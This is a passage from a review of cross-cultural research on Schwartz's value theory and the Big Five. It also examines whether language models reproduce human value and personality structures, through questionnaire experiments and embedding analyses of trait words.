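When Schwartz and colleagues refined the theory in 2012, they split six of the ten values into narrower ones. Universalism, for instance, became tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature. They also added humility and face (one's public image). Face lies between conservation and self-enhancement, and the order around the circle otherwise stayed the same. They first tested the refined theory on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries.

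Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report a much larger test in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers gave the PVQ-RR to 53,472 people in 32 languages. Rozen and colleagues compared their models' answers with these data. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the groups with equal weight, the 19 values came out in exactly the predicted order.

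To measure how well each group's map matched this combined map, they rotated it toward the combined map and calculated Tucker's congruence for each of the two dimensions. The first dimension separates values with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) from those with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement), and all 49 groups had a congruence above .90 on it. The second largely separates growth values (openness and self-transcendence) from self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement), and 40 groups exceeded .90 on it. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85, and South Korea was between .85 and .90.

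The 19 values are also harder to tell apart in some places than in others. Achievement, power over people and power through wealth formed three clearly separate values in only about half of the groups. The fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and it tended to be better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people are struggling to get by. The three humility items were consistent enough to meet the researchers' modest standard in only four groups, so a language model that answers them inconsistently may be no worse than people.

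The self-transcendence, openness and conservation values reached metric invariance across all 49 groups, and self-enhancement came close after some adjustments. None of the four reached scalar invariance, so researchers cannot safely compare their average levels across groups. Most of the groups were also convenience samples, and many participants were young. The 271 South Koreans had an average age of 21 and the 6,867 Americans an average age of 44, so some of the differences between the two samples may be due to age.

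### The shared priority order

People in different countries also largely agree on which values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi averaged ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries. Benevolence came first and self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Each country's ten averages correlated with those of the other countries at a mean of .92. The mean correlation was .90 among teachers in 56 countries and .91 among students in 54. The 49 groups that answered the PVQ-RR ranked the values in a similar order. The two kinds of benevolence were at the top, followed by the two kinds of self-direction, and tradition and the two kinds of power were at the bottom.

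Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this order helps societies function. Families and other small groups depend on cooperation, so parents everywhere teach benevolence early and often. Universalism matters somewhat less because it mainly concerns outsiders. They present this explanation as plausible but untested.

The clearest exceptions are in Africa. In all the black African samples of teachers and students, conformity ranked first and self-direction ranked unusually low. The same was true of students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African student samples correlated .73 on average with the worldwide ranking of values but .94 with the average of the other African samples, which suggests that they share a different ranking rather than that the students answered carelessly.

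Because the usual order is so widely shared, a model can match a country's priorities without knowing anything about that country. If it gave the worldwide averages every time, it would correlate about .90 with a typical national sample. Correlations this high can also hide real differences. The averages of teachers and students correlated .93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. An invented example shows how badly the correlation can mislead:

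| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide average | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| People in one country | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Model answering as them | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The model's scores correlate .87 with the country's. But people in this country care more than most about security and tradition and less about self-direction, while the model scores security and tradition below the worldwide average and self-direction above it. The worldwide averages correlate more highly with the country's scores, at .96. If we subtract those averages from both sets of scores before correlating them, the correlation is −.96.

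Schwartz and Bardi recommend interpreting human groups in the same way, by comparing them with a worldwide baseline. A test of a model could also focus on countries that rank the values in an unusual order, such as Ghana, or on the values that vary most. In the 49 groups, the middle half of the averages for tradition spanned about 0.6 points, compared with 0.15 for personal security. Without scalar invariance, though, some of that spread may reflect differences in how people in different countries use the questionnaire.

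### Which deviations in structure are real

The structure of values is harder to estimate than a ranking of their averages. Even if two values are unrelated in a population, their correlation in a sample of 200 people can easily be anywhere from −.14 to .14, which is enough to make neighbouring values swap places on a map of that structure.

*Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, 2008) tried to separate chance deviations from real differences between cultures. It used the original survey of 56 or 57 single values, with a sample of students and a sample of teachers from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well. Chance explained some of the deviations from that average, but not all. The theory fitted students better than teachers, and Western samples better than non-Western ones. The contrast between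 growth and protection values was also sharper in more developed countries.

*Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz and Sagiv, 1995) reports that about 16% of single values fell outside their expected region in the average sample. Many of these had moved only to an adjacent region, and Schwartz attributes about two-thirds of such moves to statistical error. A few values, including self-respect, detachment and being healthy, seem to change meaning between cultures.

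Some deviations come from the questionnaire. The original survey did not distinguish several of the ten values in six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda. Schwartz and Bardi point out that rating abstract values, out of context and on a complicated scale, is unsuitable for part of the world's population. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. Schwartz and collaborators therefore introduced the Portrait Values Questionnaire in 2001, which replaced the abstract values with descriptions of people.

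The change seems to have improved the fit a lot. In an earlier analysis of 53 teacher samples that had answered the original survey, the average congruence with the overall structure was about .53. For the same ten values measured with the PVQ-RR, it was .95, although the samples also differed. Even with the PVQ-RR, Ghana and the Philippines still matched poorly. The Ghanaians answered in English, so translation can't explain their result. Their result also means that English speakers do not all share one value structure, so a model prompted in English could match Americans without matching Ghanaians.

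### The opposition that weakens

The distances on an MDS map show which values are closer than others, but not whether two values actually conflict. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) therefore examined the correlations themselves in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*. They combined ten surveys from 104 countries, which used several different questionnaires, and found this overall pattern:

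| Higher-order values | Position on the circle | Usual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | Negative |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | Negative |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | Positive |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | Positive |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | Negative |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | Negative |

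Two of the neighbouring pairs correlate negatively. This is compatible with the circle, because the theory requires only that neighbours correlate more positively than values further apart. In *Relations between values vary with economic development*, Rudnev calls it a common misconception that neighbours must correlate positively. Centring contributes to the negative correlations because there are only four broad values.

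In most countries, the main division is between social and personal values. The four higher-order values are more independent of each other in richer countries, where the correlations between neighbouring values were weaker. Richer countries were also the only ones where growth values clearly opposed self-protection values. An earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Peter Schmidt suggests one reason. They sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. Four of the groups, with about 80% of the people, differed mainly in whether they favoured social or personal values. The fifth, which valued both openness and self-transcendence highly, was larger in richer countries and empty in some poorer ones.

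Researchers agree more about the circle's weaker fit in less developed societies than about what it means for the theory. In *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) analysed 71 representative samples from 32 countries in the European Social Survey. They concluded that the data supported the circle, though it fitted somewhat less well in these societies. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall (2012) objected to the word "somewhat". Using 98 samples from the same survey, they estimated how much of the variation in people's answers each opposition between values explained. The share for growth against protection ranged from 22% in Austria in 2002 to 2% in Turkey in 2008.

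The second dimension explained less than 5% of the variance in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. One of the 21 items contributes about that much on its own, so the dimension was almost absent. The opposition between social and personal values did not depend on development, and Strack and Dobewall conclude that only this opposition is universal.

This could be consistent with the 49-group study, in which Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine all had a congruence above .90 on the second dimension. Tucker's coefficient measures whether values have the same relative positions on a dimension, not how far apart they are. Squashing a circle into a narrow ellipse would leave the congruence at 1 on both dimensions. Romanians could therefore have growth values at one end and protection values at the other, as Austrians do, but differ much less from one another in how they balance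 the two. Congruence alone would miss this difference, so a test of whether a model reproduces Romanian or Turkish structure should also compare the correlations.

Answering habits may account for some of the weakening. In Turkey in 2008, a general tendency to give high or low answers to every item accounted for 32% of the variation, compared with 12% in Belgium in 2006. Samples where this tendency was stronger also showed less contrast between growth and protection. However, Rudnev and colleagues centred their data to correct for this and still found a similar link with development across several questionnaires, so the weakening is probably real. It is less certain that the opposition ever vanishes, because the strongest evidence for this comes from the survey's 21-item questionnaire, which distinguishes only seven of the ten values.

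### Structure among people and among countries

All of these correlations describe how people within a group differ from one another. Researchers can also reduce each country to its average scores and correlate those across countries, and the result may be quite different. Suppose that three people in each of three countries rate power and humility:

| | Person 1: power, humility | Person 2: power, humility | Person 3: power, humility | Country average |
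|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Country B | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Country C | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

Within every country, people who care more about power care less about humility, so the correlation is −1, but across the country averages it is +1. This could happen if country C has a steep social hierarchy, which encourages people both to seek rank and to defer to those above them. If a researcher pools all nine people, the two patterns cancel out and the correlation is 0.

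Real value structures differ much less than this between the individual and country levels. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) compared them in *Are individual level and country level value structures different*, using data from the original survey in 53 and 66 countries. The structures were substantially similar but not identical. Some of the difference came from the small sample of countries, and some from particular items that fell in different places on the map at the two levels.

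The difference between value structure among individuals and among countries affects how researchers should test a model. If they have it answer as one typical person from each of 50 countries and correlate the answers across countries, they get a country-level structure. They should compare it with the structure found in human country averages, not the circle found among individuals.

### Whether the questionnaire builds in the circle

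Some of the methods used to test the circle make it easier to find. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite evidence that MDS is biased toward circular arrangements, and they object that researchers have to interpret the maps by eye. The 49-group study avoided judgement by eye, but its target map came from the same 49 groups, which makes a good match more likely. The questionnaire's author also had to approve every translation, which makes the translations more consistent but could also make the items fit the theory better than everyday wording in some languages would.

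Steinmetz and colleagues applied a stricter test to 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, drawn from 88 studies and the European Social Survey and covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations, then checked whether the correlations in each cluster fell steadily with distance around the circle. Three clusters fitted well and had roughly the predicted order. Strack and Dobewall describe two others as having essentially one dimension, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security at one end and the other five values at the other. Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey made up one of these two. The full circle therefore passes a strict test in only some populations, but those results show that it is not just a product of MDS.

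Schwartz has another kind of evidence that the method can reject a prediction. The original survey included items such as inner harmony and meaning in life to test for a possible eleventh value, spirituality. These items formed their own region in only 42% of samples, even under a relaxed criterion, so Schwartz did not add spirituality to the list.

It is harder to show that the ten values cover everything people care about. Like the translated personality inventories, a value questionnaire can measure only what its items cover. Schwartz therefore encouraged local researchers to add values they thought were missing, and in 19 samples they did. Nearly all the added values fit into a suitable existing region; for example, chastity fell in tradition. The one exception was a set of four values about good citizenship, which formed a new region between security and conformity among Polish teachers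 but fell within security among Polish students. Schwartz also looked for large empty areas on the maps, which would suggest a missing kind of value, and found none.

These checks make it unlikely that the theory omits a whole side of the circle. They are less able to detect a narrower value that matters greatly in one culture, such as filial piety (the duty to respect and care for one's parents), because a few added items may not be enough to form a separate region. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research, lists filial piety as a component of values alongside Schwartz's theory. The closest item in the original survey is honouring parents and elders, which fell in the conformity region in 93% of samples. With only one such item, the survey could not show whether respondents in China or elsewhere treat filial piety as a separate value.

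## Whether models show human structure when questioned in English

A model can carry an English-centred structure over into Korean or Turkish only if it shows that structure in English. Most experiments on the structure of models' answers have used English, so they provide a baseline. They give different results for the priority order, the value circle and the Big Five.

### Five ways of asking about values

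Rozen and colleagues gave the English PVQ-RR to six models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Each model received all 57 items at once, so that one session could stand for one respondent. The researchers used five prompts and ran each one 300 times at both temperatures. For each set of runs, they made an MDS map of the 19 values and measured how much it differed from a map made from human answers.

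| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Misfit across models and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | A title and a surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Invented character | Two or three sentences that the model wrote earlier | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | One value that the person holds | 0.10 to 0.23 |

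The models reproduced the human order of value priorities fairly well. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order was above .8, and with value anchors it was between .75 and .85. Rozen and colleagues also compared their human ranking with one from representative European samples and found a correlation of .79, so the models agree with the human benchmark about as well as other human data do. The one clear failure was GPT-4 with the plain prompt. It ranked obeying rules first and caring for those close to them 18th, whereas people rank these 16th and first.

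Since most countries share roughly the same order, these correlations are weak evidence about any one culture. The models' departures from that order are more informative. With value anchors at temperature 0, four models ranked tolerance of people who are different first and the other two ranked it third, while people rank it sixth. All six models ranked humility between 7th and 11th, compared with 15th for people, and five of the six ranked hedonism 13th or lower, compared with 9th. The models also rated power over others even lower than people do. If a model applied its English priorities to other languages, these differences should appear there too, and they would be easier to recognize than a high overall correlation.

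The correlations among values were much harder to reproduce. On the usual version of the misfit measure, two maps of 19 randomly scattered points have an average misfit of about 0.92. GPT-4 scored 0.92 and 0.88 with the plain prompt, so its answers showed almost none of the human circular structure. Giving a model a persona usually lowered the misfit, but by very different amounts. When the prompts used names, the misfit was 0.71 for Gemini at temperature 0 and 0.12 for the smaller Gemma at temperature 0.7.

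Value anchors worked for every model. When Rozen and colleagues asked the two Llama models the questions one at a time, anchoring again gave the best fit (0.14 to 0.18).

### Why anchoring produces a circle

An anchor such as "obeying all rules and laws" concerns one value, and the prompt doesn't mention the other 18. To see how the models scored those, Rozen and colleagues ordered the scores by each value's distance from the anchored value on Schwartz's circle. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and values on the far side lowest. In every model except the smaller Gemma, the average scores followed a sine wave.

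An invented example with the four higher-order values shows that this pattern is enough to create a circle. Each row is one run, and each column lists the runs' scores for one value.

| Value in the prompt | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Openness | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
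| Conservation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Across the four runs, self-transcendence and self-enhancement have a correlation of −1, because whenever one goes up the other goes down by the same amount. Openness and conservation also have a correlation of −1, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0. On an MDS map, the four values would form a square with opposites at opposite corners.

With more values the square becomes a circle. Suppose that value i sits at angle θᵢ, that the anchor sits at angle α, and that the model's score is

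scoreᵢ = mᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − α)

where mᵢ is the average importance of the value and A is how strongly the anchor moves the answers. If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between two values i and j across runs is

rᵢⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

For 19 evenly spaced values, this is about .95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and close to −1 for opposites. The averages mᵢ no longer appear in the formula, so a model can get the circle right and the priority order wrong, or the reverse.

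The model produced the curve in this formula. When told to care for others, it gave low scores to power, although the prompt had not mentioned power. The researchers chose the even spread of anchors. At temperature 0, the same prompt gives nearly the same answers each time, so 300 anchored runs amount to only a few dozen different respondents.

Real people are also far less consistent than respondents who follow the formula exactly. The misfit score may not show this, since it compares the positions of the values after rescaling the maps. A model whose correlations are much too strong could still produce a map that looks right.

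### The same test on newer models

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, repeated the experiment with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, both from 2025. They used the older 40-item questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values and a longer prompt based on Schwartz's definitions. For example, the prompt for power describes a person who values social status, prestige and dominance over people and resources.

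They scored each model's map as 1 minus its misfit, so higher is better. Scores ranged from .71 to .88, while random maps of ten values would average about .17. Every model produced a circle, but newer models did not score higher. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, averaged .86, while the newer Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B averaged .82 and .77. The anchored scores in the earlier study would be .77 to .90 on the same scale, but the comparison is loose because the questionnaires differed.

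The follow-up also tested whether the mix of simulated people matters. In one version, each of the ten values had an equal share of the sample. In another, the shares followed human survey data, in which up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Answers from the model without a value prompt represented these people. The average score rose only from .79 to .83. The change may be small partly because respondents who all answer close to the group average add almost nothing to the correlations, so those devoted to a single value still determine the shape of the map.

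Yehudai and colleagues then tested whether the simulated values correlate with other traits and behaviour as they do in people. They gave the models questionnaires on personality, everyday behaviour, helping others and giving to charity, correlated each answer with each value, and compared the results with published human correlations. Agreement averaged .78 for a game about giving money away, .73 for everyday behaviour and .64 for the Big Five, but only .39 for general helpfulness. So a model told to value achievement also changes its answers on other questionnaires, in roughly the direction expected from human studies.

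### Whether the researchers built in the circle

Both studies took their prompts from Schwartz's theory and then found Schwartz's circle, so the prompts themselves may have produced the result. The anchors in the earlier study came from a questionnaire that Julie Lee, Schwartz and others based on the same list of values. Their wording differs from the PVQ-RR, but they cover the circle evenly, and the derivation above shows how much the result depends on that even coverage. If every anchor had concerned either rules or excitement, the answers would have varied mainly along one dimension.

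Overlap in wording explains part of the result. A model told to protect nature will agree with an item about protecting nature, whether or not it has learned how values are related. But the overlap doesn't explain why the same model rates wealth lower. The definitions in the follow-up study contain more clues, since the one for tradition also mentions being humble and the one for conformity mentions obedience. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the definitions with only the values' names, the expected oppositions appeared less consistently, so some of the structure came from the prompts.

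The models may also be able to reproduce Schwartz's circle because their training data included many descriptions of it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models for signs that they had memorized questionnaire items or how to score them. It found strong contamination for popular questionnaires, including the 40-item one used in the follow-up study.

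Two findings suggest that the circle doesn't depend entirely on the anchors or the questionnaire. In the earlier study, the larger Gemma had a misfit of 0.15 when its prompts gave only a random age, gender, job and hobby and mentioned no values, slightly better than its 0.17 with anchors. The follow-up had the models answer yes or no to statements about politics, religion and ethics that a language model had written for a different study of model behaviour. Models told to value conservation and models told to value openness tended to agree with different statements, and so did models told to value self-enhancement and models told to value self-transcendence.

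The most plausible explanation is that models have learned which values people regard as compatible, perhaps partly from texts about Schwartz, and can apply this well beyond the questionnaire. Neither study ran the stricter test of anchoring the models on values from outside the theory, such as filial piety, and checking where these fall on the map.

### Whether the benchmark can identify a culture

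Rozen and colleagues used a benchmark that pools 49 cultural groups, so a good fit doesn't show that a model has an American structure, even though every question was in English. If each person counts equally, Americans make up about 13% of the benchmark and South Koreans about 0.5%. The name prompt used surnames from five ethnic groups, but the published maps combine all five groups, so they can't show whether the structure changed with the name. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that agreement may vary with the human population chosen for comparison.

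The human data are public, so comparing the models with Americans and South Koreans separately would be simple, but it might show little. All 49 groups closely match the combined map on the dimension that separates social from personal values, so a model that fits the combined map will fit most countries reasonably well.

Anchoring also makes local differences harder to find. In Turkey and Romania, people differ much less in how they balance growth against self-protection than in how they balance social against personal values. In the formula, most people's anchors would therefore lie near the social or the personal end, which would flatten the circle into an ellipse even if everyone followed the same curve. A researcher who spreads the anchors evenly gets a circle for any country. So telling the model to answer as a Turk who holds each value in turn would hide the flattening that distinguishes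 the Turkish structure.

### Personality depends on who counts as a respondent

The results for personality depend on what varies between respondents, which is why they seem contradictory. A correlation is calculated over a particular set of respondents, and researchers have built these sets in three ways.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Companies built and trained them differently | Most of the Big Five merge |
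| Repeated runs of one model | Chance in the choice of words | Little variation, or noise |
| Simulated people | The prompt describes different people | From no clear factors to five |

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ran the largest comparison of models. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. Items written for people did not, but some adapted ones did. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or higher, so they were effectively one trait. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

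Training is a likely explanation. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it shifted their scores toward socially desirable traits. If a model scored 3 out of 5 on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability before this training, and 4.5 on all three afterward, and many other models changed in the same way, the three traits would correlate almost perfectly across the before and after scores, because all three would reflect how much training had changed each model. That correlation would not show whether a model can portray someone who is kind but disorganized. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk and likewise warn against reading the scores as human-like profiles.

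Rerunning one model removes the differences in training, but its answers often vary too little to correlate. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 English statements, which cover Schwartz's 19 values. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave nearly the same ranking every time. The researchers treat the structure as undefined when the rankings vary too little to support a map. Where they could draw a map, it reflects which statements move together when a model's word choice varies, while the human map reflects disagreements between people. A good overall match could also hide a poor match in one region of Schwartz's circle of values.

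Simulated people come closest to a human sample, and results with them have improved. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 1,000 personas from the age, sex, job, income and similar details of real people in a British survey, and took another 150 short character descriptions from an existing collection. They sent each item in a separate request that left out the model's earlier answers, so only the persona could keep the answers consistent.

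With the demographic personas, GPT-4's traits overlapped so much that the researchers could not estimate the five-factor model. With the character descriptions, GPT-4's loadings were close to human ones for four traits, but nearly all the neuroticism items loaded below .40, and the traits still correlated more strongly with each other than they do in people. Petrov and colleagues point out that age and income say little about personality, whereas the character descriptions mention habits and preferences. Describing someone only as a 45-year-old nurse gives a model little basis for rating that person as talkative on one item and outgoing on the next.

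Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models far more information. A digital twin here is a model that receives a real person's answers to earlier questions and predicts that person's other answers. Zhang and Ma varied the information they gave the model, from demographics alone to everything available. They then linked correlated items in a network and used an algorithm to find clusters in it.

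Google's Gemma 4 31B produced the five expected clusters at every level of information. GPT-OSS-120B did so at four levels, DeepSeek V4-Flash at three and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus at one. By this test, some recent models recover the Big Five in English, which GPT-4 failed to do in 2024.

The clusters don't show that the twins reproduce the people they stand for. The twins' answers formed all five clusters even when Gemma was given only demographics, although its predictions of individual answers were then much worse. The grouping must therefore come largely from associations the model has learned between the items, such as between being tidy and being reliable. Zhang and Ma also found that the loadings of more than half the items differed significantly between twins and people, often because the twins' loadings were too high. Gemma's twins reached configural but not metric invariance. They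 also varied less than the people did.

In a second personality questionnaire from the same study, the human answers did not form five distinct groups, because items on agreeableness, openness and neuroticism were mixed together. A model that reproduced the textbook Big Five with clean clusters would therefore have misrepresented these people. The same could happen in Chinese or Maa, where the human structure differs much more from the Big Five.

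### Value systems from models' own words

All of these experiments apply a human theory to models. Researchers can instead look for structure in what models write, following the logic of a lexical study. One reason to do so is that questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to a model's ordinary output. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* compared eight models' answers to value and personality questionnaires with how likely the models were to give value-laden replies to real users' questions. The two profiles differed substantially.

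Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, tested whether free text preserves value content. They asked ChatGPT to elaborate on each PVQ-RR item and counted words associated with each value in the replies. The replies mostly expressed the value in the prompt, but they did not fully distinguish the socially oriented values from one another.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and built a new list of values from text that models had written. One model picked out statements that express a value, and another named the value. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers gave each of 33 models 21 value-anchoring prompts of the kind Rozen and colleagues had introduced, which produced 693 respondents. A further model scored how strongly each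 respondent's writing supported each value. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, then gave five factors.

| Factor | Values with high loadings | Nearest part of Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Universalism and benevolence together |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Stimulation |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Conformity and security, in part |
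| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | Achievement |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | None |

Schwartz separates care for one's own circle from concern for everyone, but here the two merge, much as the socially oriented values did in ChatGPT's text. None of the five factors centres on power, pleasure or tradition. The rationality factor is new, and it would be an odd central value for a person. But companies train assistants to be objective and cite evidence, so it is a natural way for their writing to differ.

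The oppositions also differ. In the models, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking. In Schwartz's theory, the opposite of caring for others is pursuing one's own success and power. The models' main contrast, between being responsible and being daring, is closer to the division between social and personal values that dominates in most human populations.

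Ye and colleagues report that their system fits the models better than Schwartz's. On one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90, their five factors scored .68, Schwartz's four higher-order values .56 and the ten values .23. So their system fits poorly too, and Schwartz's values did slightly better on another index in the same comparison. The comparison was also uneven, because Ye and colleagues derived their factors from half of the same data, whereas a program assigned the new values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The stronger evidence for their system is that it predicted which of two models would be safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the four higher-order values and 74% for the ten.

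Because the respondents were anchored models, the five factors partly reflect the prompts, as Schwartz's circle did in the earlier experiments. They also mix differences between models with differences between prompts, and the personality studies show that these two sources can produce quite different structures. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, avoided personas, compared 25 models on 300 items about how models behave, and found five other factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. These resemble neither the Big Five nor the list from Ye and colleagues, and the models' self-descriptions did not predict what they did.

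Ye and colleagues measured values only in English, and note that models' values can vary between languages. Running the same procedure on Chinese or Arabic text would show whether rationality and the merged social factor belong to the models themselves or only to how they write in English.

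## Trait words and value directions inside multilingual models

Researchers can also test whether a model has one structure for all languages by examining the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than asking it questions. They can check whether "kind" in English and its Spanish or Korean counterparts have similar neighbours inside the same model.

### Replacing people with coordinates

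A language model represents a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers, or coordinates, depend on the surrounding sentence. Researchers can correlate trait words across the coordinates, just as they would across people's ratings.

Cutler and Condon introduced this method in 2022. They took the 435 English trait words from Saucier and Goldberg's 1996 study, along with the original 899 sets of ratings. For the embeddings they used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in missing words. They gave it one sentence per trait word, such as "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and kind personality". Filling the blanks requires predicting what could stand beside the trait word. For each sentence, they averaged the two lists of 1,024 numbers that the model computed for the blanks.

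The sentence also indicates which sense of a word is relevant. In the embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "transparent" included "candid" and "frank". In the human ratings, they were "animated", "gossipy" and "meek", which suggests that some raters misunderstood the word. The model also made mistakes, such as placing "weariless" next to "lethargic".

For 75% of the 94,395 pairs of words, the correlation had the same sign in the embeddings as in the human ratings. Most of the pairs whose signs differed had correlations close to zero in the ratings. The correlations were much stronger in the embeddings, averaging .25 in absolute size compared with .09 in the ratings.

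Cutler and Condon extracted five components from each dataset. Agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness each had a counterpart in the embeddings, with congruence between .79 and .85, at or just below the usual threshold for fair similarity. Neuroticism and intellect had no clear counterparts. Without rotation, the fourth component mixed "emotional" and "melancholic" with "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven words had their highest loading on the fifth.

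The three successful components held up when the researchers changed the sentence or the word list, but the choice of model mattered more. A model built to detect toxic comments produced only one clear factor. None of the 18 models they tried had separate components for neuroticism and intellect.

The English structure that this method finds is closer to the three factors of affiliation, dynamism and order, which De Raad and colleagues found to replicate best across human languages, than to the full Big Five. This makes it harder to detect a model that imposes English structure on other languages, because many of those languages share these three factors anyway.

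### English and Spanish words in one model

Cutler and Condon also ran a small test with XLM, a model that covers 100 languages, analysing the 435 English words together with Spanish translations. The first component separated the English words from the Spanish ones. The second was affiliation. The third had features of dynamism, with "energetic" and "imaginative" at one end and "docile" and "scrupulous" at the other. The fourth mixed dynamism with order.

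The first component isn't evidence that the two languages have different personality structures. To see why, suppose that each word has four coordinates, and that the first two depend on its meaning and the last two on its language.

| Word | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| kind | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| rude | −1, 1, 2, −2 |
| amable (kind) | 1, −1, −2, 2 |
| grosero (rude) | −1, 1, −2, 2 |

"Kind" and "rude" correlate at .6 because they are both English, while "kind" and "amable" correlate at −.6 even though they mean the same thing. Language accounts for most of the variation, so it forms the first component. But if we subtract each language's average list from the lists for its words, "kind" and "amable" become identical. So two languages can have exactly the same trait structure even when the language component is strong.

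The second component is better evidence of a shared structure, suggesting that XLM places warm and cold traits along a similar line in English and Spanish. The evidence for dynamism is weaker, and order did not form a clear component of its own.

The test can't show that the model reproduces a Spanish structure, because the Spanish words were translated from the English list with Google Translate. The 435 English words became only 371 different Spanish ones, so some English distinctions disappeared, and any trait with a word in Spanish but not in English was left out. Cutler and Condon acknowledge that a list drawn from Spanish itself would be better. They also analysed the two languages together, which favours components that the languages share. A stricter test would extract factors from native Spanish words alone and compare them with ratings by Spanish speakers. XLM would be a poor choice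 for that test, since it recovered the human factors less well than DeBERTa even in English.

Siddique, Bertero and Fung (2018), in *GlobalTrait*, give a reason to distrust translated trait words. They tried to recognize people's Big Five traits from their writing in English, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and found that words with similar meanings in different languages don't necessarily go with the same traits. So they built a separate mapping for each trait, which moved words from the other languages close to English words that indicate the same trait. The average score in those three languages, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 65 to 73.4. This suggests that the link between words and traits is partly local, although the method fits the other languages to English.

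### Later work on traits and values

Recent embedding studies disagree about how much personality structure trait words contain. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used word sets from classic lexical studies and found one general factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated .86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's human ratings. Zhou and colleagues also got a factor for being a good person when they extracted only one factor from their Chinese ratings, so finding such a factor in a model is weak evidence of which culture the model resembles.

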